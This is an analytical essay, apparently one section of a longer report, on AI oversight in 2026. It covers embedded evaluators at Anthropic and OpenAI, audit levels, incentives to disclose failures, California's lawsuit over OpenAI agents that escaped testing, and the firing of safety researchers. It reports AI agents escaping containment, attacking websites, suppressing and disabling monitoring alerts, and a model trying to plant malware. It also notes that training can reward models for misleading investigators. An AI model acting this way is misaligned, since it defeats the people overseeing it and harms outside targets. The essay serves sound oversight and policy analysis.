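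Automated monitoring will not catch every incident. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited in Sidhu's paper, found that 38.3% of the incidents in a set of generative AI cloud services were reported by people rather than automated monitors. These reports tend to be complaints in ordinary language, so someone has to work out whether the AI was responsible and get the logs before the company deletes them. Matias and Zhang add that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimize this. Investigators therefore can't rely on a model's own account of what it did.

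In the 2026 break-ins, the contractor Irregular ran the tests behind the incidents at both Meta and Google. If the two companies had filed separate reports in California, the form would not have required them to say who ran the tests, and the anonymized summary might not have revealed the connection. An official with all the reports and the power to ask a follow-up question could have found it quickly and warned Irregular's other customers.

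## Outside evaluators and what they are allowed to see

Incident reports reach a regulator only after something has gone wrong and the developer has noticed. Outside evaluators can look earlier and find faults that the developer has missed or would rather not discuss. How much they find depends largely on their access. A member of the public can only use a released model. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer, may also see unreleased models and internal records and talk to staff. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit embedded evaluators, on quite different terms.

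### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

Developers know their models best and can spend the most on testing them, but people who build a safeguard tend to test it against attacks they have already thought of. Early in 2026, an employee of METR, the nonprofit that later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. METR says the employee found several new vulnerabilities.

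Developers also have a stake in their test results, since a bad one can delay a product. Even an honest developer has trouble convincing others that its results are reliable. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, all of OpenAI's evidence that its new safeguards would work came from its own tests.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information alone would not solve this problem. Companies have good reasons to keep many relevant details confidential, and interpreting those details takes expertise. Independent experts could instead examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, as financial auditors do.

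Outside review can also change what a company says about itself. METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger from models that automate AI research. When METR published its review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report in ways the two had already discussed.

### Public use and protected research accounts

Researchers can learn a lot about a public model through ordinary use. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began printing passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. The *Science* study of flattery in 11 AI systems also needed no special access. But users can't see unreleased models, training records or other people's conversations, so a researcher who finds a fault may not know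 what caused it or how often it occurs.

Members of the public can publish what they find without asking the company, but the company can close their accounts, and its terms of service may prohibit probing for faults. The image-generation company Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he posted evidence that its model could reproduce frames from well-known films.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith, including by red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The legal promise is not to sue researchers who follow the company's disclosure rules. The technical promise is not to suspend researchers' accounts for doing the research.

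The obvious objection is that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. The paper suggests that a university or another trusted body could approve researchers' accounts in advance, or that suspended researchers could appeal through a transparent process. Either would give the company less control over who counts as a researcher. Several developers already run access programs for researchers, but they choose the participants, and the paper considers these programs a poor substitute.

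A company's promise can't bind a prosecutor, however. Brundage and colleagues want governments as well as developers to create safe harbors. Their safe harbors would also cover auditors but protect only those who follow established good practice, so that victims of careless testing still have a remedy.

In a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and another group of colleagues dealt with what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats other companies' models too, but a researcher who wants to warn them all may have to find a contact at each. The paper proposes three changes:

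- Researchers would use a standard report form that identifies the system, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it.
- Developers would run disclosure programs that accept a broad range of flaws, with a safe harbor for the people who report them. Many software companies already do this for security bugs.
- A coordinating center would pass each report to every company that the flaw might affect.

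This would make it easier to share failures with others, which the Frontier Model Forum does only among its members. It would also let someone with no connection to a developer start the process, which the Forum's agreement does not. But it would do little about failures inside a company. No outside researcher, however well protected, could have found the message board that OpenAI's agents were using in May 2026.

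### Government testing before release

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Safety Research, Testing and Evaluation with Anthropic and OpenAI* adds that the institute planned to suggest safety improvements. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. It named the US institute, its British counterpart, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its testers.

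Governments also have knowledge that private testers lack. For example, some tests of whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon require people with access to classified information. The public will probably never read those results in full. For other tests, the government can publish its own report or leave the developer to summarize the findings. OpenAI said in its survey response that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant", which gives the company considerable discretion over what to report.

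In the British institute's test of Mythos 5, the model tried to get malware into a real software project. The incident shows that government testing can uncover serious misbehavior and that the tests themselves need strong containment.

The American agreements were voluntary, so a company could stop providing models. The government can also lose interest. The institute, since renamed, is the underfunded testing center that has stopped publishing its research. The European Union has more power over models on its market. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer that refuses.

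Testing shortly before release can also come too late, whoever does it. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published in September 2026, Apollo Research argued that such tests could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behavior arose much earlier in development. Most of the agents ran on a purely internal model, which a pre-release test would never have covered. Apollo sells AI monitoring software and wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but this point is hard to dispute. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its models, such as whether monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to an alarm.

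Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found in a 2026 paper that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information. The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. METR had more access than most evaluators for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer shared its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. But METR relied partly on what the companies told it, and needed their approval to disclose non-public information.

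### The pilot inside OpenAI

On July 21, 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research began a three-week test of how OpenAI monitors its agents internally. OpenAI announced the same day that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the test was separate from the investigation of that attack. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the two researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

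By August 11, the evaluators had found several new weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, released on October 22. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They had agreed to these terms because they did not intend the pilot to provide full public transparency, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

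OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Their findings also covered the system only as of July 21 or earlier, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The summary therefore can't show how good the monitoring was by October. The summary appeared 72 days after the pilot ended, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

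Still, two outsiders found faults in three weeks that OpenAI's own staff had missed. The feedback loop seems to have worked well for the company, which says it acted on those faults, but everyone else has to take its word for that.

### Anthropic's pledge and what it has done since

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called on developers to bring outside evaluators into their laboratories and pledged that Anthropic would do it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same and said evaluators would have "employee-like access".

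In October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, another Reuters report, says that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR's staff as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks.

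Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material. However, Anthropic chooses its own inspectors, which a bank cannot do.

METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights afterwards. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business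 owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, so they cannot, for example, hold its shares or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR published reviews of two sections of the August risk report on October 20 and November 5. Both assess arguments that Anthropic had written. A report on a question that METR chose itself would test the new arrangement better, especially if the answer embarrassed the company.

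### OpenAI's November agreements

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Each organization has its own questions and access.

| Assessor | Question | Time or scope | Main access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI detect it? | Six people for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data and records; monitoring systems |
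| Goodfire | What is happening inside models as they train? | Continuing work, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Internal models and systems |
| METR | What misbehavior did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss? | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during training, records of its behavior, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests; many past transcripts |

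Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether it would show in a model's reasoning. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. OpenAI has also tentatively agreed to let METR test its monitoring again. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

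OpenAI controls much of what Apollo can see. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. The company agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavorable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

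Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a manager told the team to ignore an alarm. Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as a record of the decision. If OpenAI refused to confirm the statement, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip. But if the instruction was spoken and left no record, OpenAI could keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them.

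The redaction rules are better than those for the July pilot. OpenAI can remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect readers' ability to judge it. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work was essential to the agreement.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any of the four agreements. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's general protocols also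 cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly if that process fails. The committee will receive Transluce's findings without redactions, so at least some people outside OpenAI's management will see all of them.

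Transluce has agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will not see them. If Transluce found that an internal model was prone to the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, it could tell the committee but not Hugging Face's customers or other developers.

### Do OpenAI's terms fall short?

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of assessors and welcomed the voluntary program, but concluded that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

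Much of the criticism concerns conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee worried about reprisals would probably not contact Apollo under those terms.

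A short list of approved interviewees can leave out everyone who knows about a problem, even if the company draws it up fairly. Suppose five of 200 relevant employees know about a serious fault, and OpenAI picks 20 of the 200 at random. The list has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. If managers choose people who can best explain the official procedures, the chance may well be lower. Access to Slack would let an evaluator search for the fault and then ask to interview the people who had discussed it.

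Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company under independent investigation should not have the final say over so much of it, or set different terms for each assessor. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's work will be less expansive than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same question. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI's own announcement supports the point about METR.

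Goodfire's role looks the least independent. The company specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The work could still make models safer, but it gives outsiders weaker evidence about whether OpenAI is telling the truth.

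OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Tomek Korbak, the company's contact for the Hugging Face investigators until it dismissed him, was unconvinced and called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

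OpenAI's point about standards is fair, but Anthropic had no standard to follow either and gave METR considerably more access a month earlier. The November agreements are still much better than testing a finished model for a few days. METR can look for failures across a whole training run, and Apollo can study internal use, which almost no outsider has examined. If OpenAI expands these pilots in 2027, the gap between its promise and its program may not matter much. But it could also let them expire, and nothing in a six-week or four-month pilot obliges it to invite evaluators back, least of all those that have published harsh criticism.

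### The companies' concern about trade secrets

AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The concern is reasonable, because METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a training method that one researcher remembers could be worth a great deal to a competitor. Reuters reported in October that the two companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations.

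Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR's August 2026 security update describes two incidents that year. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels and limits the most sensitive to small internal groups. Working on a developer's own devices and premises, as the evaluators did in the July pilot, reduces the risk further.

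These precautions can make it fairly safe for an evaluator to see a secret, but they don't help the evaluator publish a finding that includes the secret. For example, a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning internally instead of in readable text. The design would be valuable to competitors and would make the model harder to monitor. An evaluator could say publicly that monitoring had become less reliable without explaining the design, but readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgment. They have more reason to trust it if the evaluator is allowed to say that something has been left out, as METR is at Anthropic and Apollo is at OpenAI.

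### From evaluation to audit

An audit is a more formal version of this work. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor would also check the company's practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audit would cover the whole organization, because a safe model can become dangerous if the company monitors it badly or lets someone steal it.

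The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice at the time of the paper, January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
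- At AAL-3, auditors would take less on trust than at AAL-2, but this level is not yet technically or organizationally feasible.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had materially deceived them.

By this standard, METR's access at Anthropic looks close to AAL-2. OpenAI's agreements resemble AAL-2 in covering training and internal use, but each assessor sees only the part of the company that OpenAI chooses. The levels also help readers avoid overestimating what the access announced by both companies can establish. Even an evaluator with an employee's access could not rule out deliberate deception, because employees can be deceived too.

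The conclusions of an AI audit may also become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it. The paper therefore proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when any of its assumptions no longer holds. Under this rule, the METR and Redwood findings about OpenAI's monitoring might have lapsed before the public read them.

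A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, and in 2002 Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. They also recommend standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favorable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and these organizations could gain work from its proposals, though a strict accreditation body would also restrict them.

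Laws mostly leave outside evaluation up to developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require an audit. Illinois has an audit law for frontier developers. A developer can decline to renew an evaluator's contract, but it can't lawfully refuse an audit that a statute requires. A required audit could still be shallow. If a statute required only that a company hire an auditor, a friendly firm could read the company's documents and approve them.

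President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force, on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible, and notes that the company did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. If he is right on both counts, OpenAI can satisfy the accord with much less access than Altman promised two and a half weeks before signing it.

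## Competition, lawsuits and the cost of admitting a failure

Outside evaluators see only part of a developer's records, and most reporting laws apply only after serious harm. A developer therefore often decides for itself whether to admit a failure that nobody else knows about. Admitting it can bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, and stopping work to fix it lets competitors get ahead.

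### A simple model of disclosure

Suppose disclosing a failure costs a company D. If the company hides the failure, there is a chance p that others find out, which would cost the company H. In this simple model, the company gains by disclosing if D is less than p times H.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosing a failure costs a company 10 (D), being caught hiding it costs 50 (H), and the probability of being caught is 0.1 (p). Hiding the failure then costs 5 on average, so the company hides it. If outsiders get better at detecting failures and p rises to 0.3, hiding costs 15 on average and the company discloses. A safe harbor that cut D to 4 would also lead the company to disclose, even with p at 0.1.

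An episode in September 2026 fits the model. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, and promised rules for reporting such behavior. It published them on September 16. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, citing Reuters, reports that the company promised to lean toward transparency even when it was unsure whether an incident mattered. The researchers' report seems to have pushed OpenAI toward disclosure, although the company may already have been planning the rules. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary framework would be enough.

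The model leaves out a lot. A reputation for honesty can win the trust of customers and regulators, which lowers D. Employees with a conscience may refuse to keep a secret, which raises p. Disclosure also helps rivals avoid the same mistake, which is good for the public but bad for the company. The model also assumes that the company knows about the failure. If admitting failures would hurt a company, it may prefer not to look for them. Anthropic found its three break-ins only by searching 141,000 test runs.

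### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can try to remove the temptation by deciding how it will respond to a bad test result before it has one, and before a product launch depends on that decision. Anthropic did so in September 2023 with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. If its models improved faster than it could build the required safeguards, Anthropic committed to temporarily stop training more powerful ones.

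The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. The October 2024 version said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

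Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, went much further. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead promised to publish roadmaps for planned safeguards and regular reports on its models' risks. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead".

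One objection is that a promise to pause is useful only when a developer has strong reasons not to pause, and those reasons are strongest when competitors are close behind. If four developers were level with one another and all adopted Anthropic's new rule, none would pause, even if all four thought their models were too dangerous, because none would have a significant lead. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, found the change understandable but told TIME he was worried that danger could now build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

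Revising a safety policy can reflect learning. For example, regulators of gene-splicing research relaxed their rules after tests showed that altered bacteria were less dangerous than scientists had feared. When a company revises its policy, outsiders can ask whether it has new evidence about the danger or only about its competitors. Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pause was about its competitors, and would have been just as strong if its models had become more dangerous.

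The timing of a revision is also informative. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to exclude some insider threats. About a week later, it announced that it was applying that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that a company shouldn't quietly weaken a standard just before having to meet it.

Version 3.0 looks like a retreat on pausing, but it is an improvement on openness, since METR has reviewed parts of the risk reports that the policy introduced. A retreat can still be the right decision, and a lone pause might have achieved little if Anthropic is right about its competitors. A company that sincerely holds this view should say what its rivals would have to do for it to pause, and should support rules that bind all of them. Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown with a narrow antitrust waiver in September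 2026, which is some evidence that Anthropic's view is sincere.

Developers can still pause without a standing promise, but usually not for long. OpenAI's 2026 pause in training its most capable models was short compared with the years that developers have been competing. The company announced the pause on September 25 and ended it on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire's account of California's lawsuit, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

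### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Mint describes it as the first state lawsuit specifically over the agents' cyberattacks. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims.

One claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. He also accuses the company of failing to monitor continuously, as its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for.

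The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports California's view that such testing endangers companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society.

Bonta says the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

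At least one detail in the complaint conflicts with OpenAI's published account. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI wrote that its own alert on July 19 led its investigators to Hugging Face's credentials the next day.

Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure his office got from the company itself. California says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The best available figure for OpenAI's public admissions is 27. This figure is secondhand: The Stochastic Parrot's *California's OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), a machine-run comparison of news coverage, attributes it to the news outlet NOTUS. If all 27 are among the 80, the public knew of roughly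 a third of them.

The two counts may not measure the same thing, though. The 80 are losses of control that OpenAI reported, and IBTimes UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as an agent reaching a website it should not have. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI gave the state few details. After the attorney general served a subpoena at the end of September, the company sent mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to the complaint.

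The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so 80 violations would total $400,000. But courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests models, either of which could matter more to the company than the penalties.

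### Do lawsuits make companies hide failures?

Bonta built much of his case from OpenAI's own statements. The complaint cites the company's October report that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, and research it published a month later showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. City & State PA (2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general had earlier written to Sam Altman that OpenAI may have broken the law "based on facts already in the public record". A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that the company should publish less.

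But the public knows about the 80 incidents only because the attorney general investigated, not because of SB 53, California's reporting law. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over documents, which the state's emergency office can't do under that law.

Lawsuits can also make carelessness more expensive. California argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's unsafe experiments. If OpenAI has to pay instead, it has a stronger reason to spend money on containment. That remains true even if other developers have the same problem, as OpenAI argues in its defense, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, for example, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios, even though few tug owners supplied them. METR has told Congress that many AI developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions,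 to restrain models during tests (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

Lawsuits can discourage companies from admitting failures while giving them more reason to prevent them. In the earlier model, with p at 0.3, the company disclosed at a cost of 10 because hiding cost 15. Suppose a new law adds 10 to the cost of a failure whether the company admits it or gets caught. Disclosure now costs 20, but hiding costs only 0.3 times 60, or 18, so the company hides the failure. It also has more reason to prevent failures, because each one now costs it 18 instead of 10. If courts add another 10 only for concealment, hiding costs 0.3 times 70, or 21, and the company discloses again. Penalties for hiding a failure therefore need to be much larger than penalties for the failure itself, particularly when outsiders are unlikely to discover it.

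Admitting errors may also lead to fewer lawsuits than lawyers fear. In the early 2000s the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that the rate of new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. But the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that admitting errors inevitably leads to a wave of lawsuits. AI developers face one added difficulty, because an attorney general who wants to set a precedent may not accept an apology and a settlement.

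Like SB 53's penalty for breaking a published safety framework, Bonta's case could encourage companies to write vaguer policies, because it is based partly on OpenAI's failure to follow its own. Legal minimum standards would limit this problem, because a company could not escape them by promising less.

An investigation of the whole industry is less likely to punish the company that discloses a failure first. An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is conducting one. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* describes it as a broad inquiry of unclear scope into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so that disclosure can't have triggered it. If the FTC asked every developer how often it had lost control of its agents,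 the companies that had already searched their logs would be at less of a disadvantage.

### Employees who know about a failure

Employees may know about a failure long before a regulator does, and the company is more likely to be found out if they feel able to speak. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

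OpenAI suspected the three researchers of giving an outside safety researcher information about the internal designs of its models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article, reports that security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called them to simultaneous meetings and fired them. In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

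The researchers dispute this. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In an open letter, the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

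All three had warned inside OpenAI about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. They had good grounds for concern, because OpenAI had found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehavior than earlier models' did. The designs are also among OpenAI's most valuable secrets, and even Anthropic keeps its designs from METR.

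Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about confidential information while trying to warn people about a real danger. OpenAI had tolerated public criticism from them before. Three weeks before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But OpenAI has also fired safety staff over alleged leaks before. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* describes the 2024 dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner later said that his supposed leak was a safety planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comment.

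Whatever the reason, the firings probably made other employees more cautious. Wang said the message to her former colleagues was that they could be next if they worked closely with outside safety groups. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also expects them to speak less freely. OpenAI could have reduced the damage by telling the researchers in writing which rule they had broken and letting someone independent review the decision. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it signed a new agreement with METR in November.

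Whistleblower law probably does not protect the conduct OpenAI says it punished. California's general law covers employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to certain people inside the company. SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic danger that some safety staff make to similar recipients. Neither law seems to cover employees who give information to a private nonprofit such as METR, even one the company has invited in.

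The researchers' warnings to their superiors might qualify for protection. If an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. But designing a model that is hard to monitor isn't necessarily illegal, and a court might not consider it the specific and substantial danger that SB 53 requires. A law could partly close this gap by protecting good-faith communication with any evaluator to whom a developer has given access.

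Money can also persuade employees to come forward. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied large corporate frauds in the United States. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can receive a share of what the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rewards help. For AI developers, a similar reward would raise p without requiring outsiders to see the company's logs.

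### Insurance and financial reporting

In the mid-1980s, American malpractice insurers began helping anesthesiologists learn from lawsuits by letting them study files on closed claims. Caplan and colleagues (1990) reviewed 1,541 of these claims and found that 522 involved breathing problems, most of which had ended in death or brain damage. They judged that better monitoring could have prevented most of the injuries in the two largest groups of breathing problems. Some insurers cut premiums for anesthesiologists who used the recommended monitors, but the specialty was already adopting them, so insurers were only partly responsible for the change. The feedback was also slow, because claims often took years to reach the researchers.

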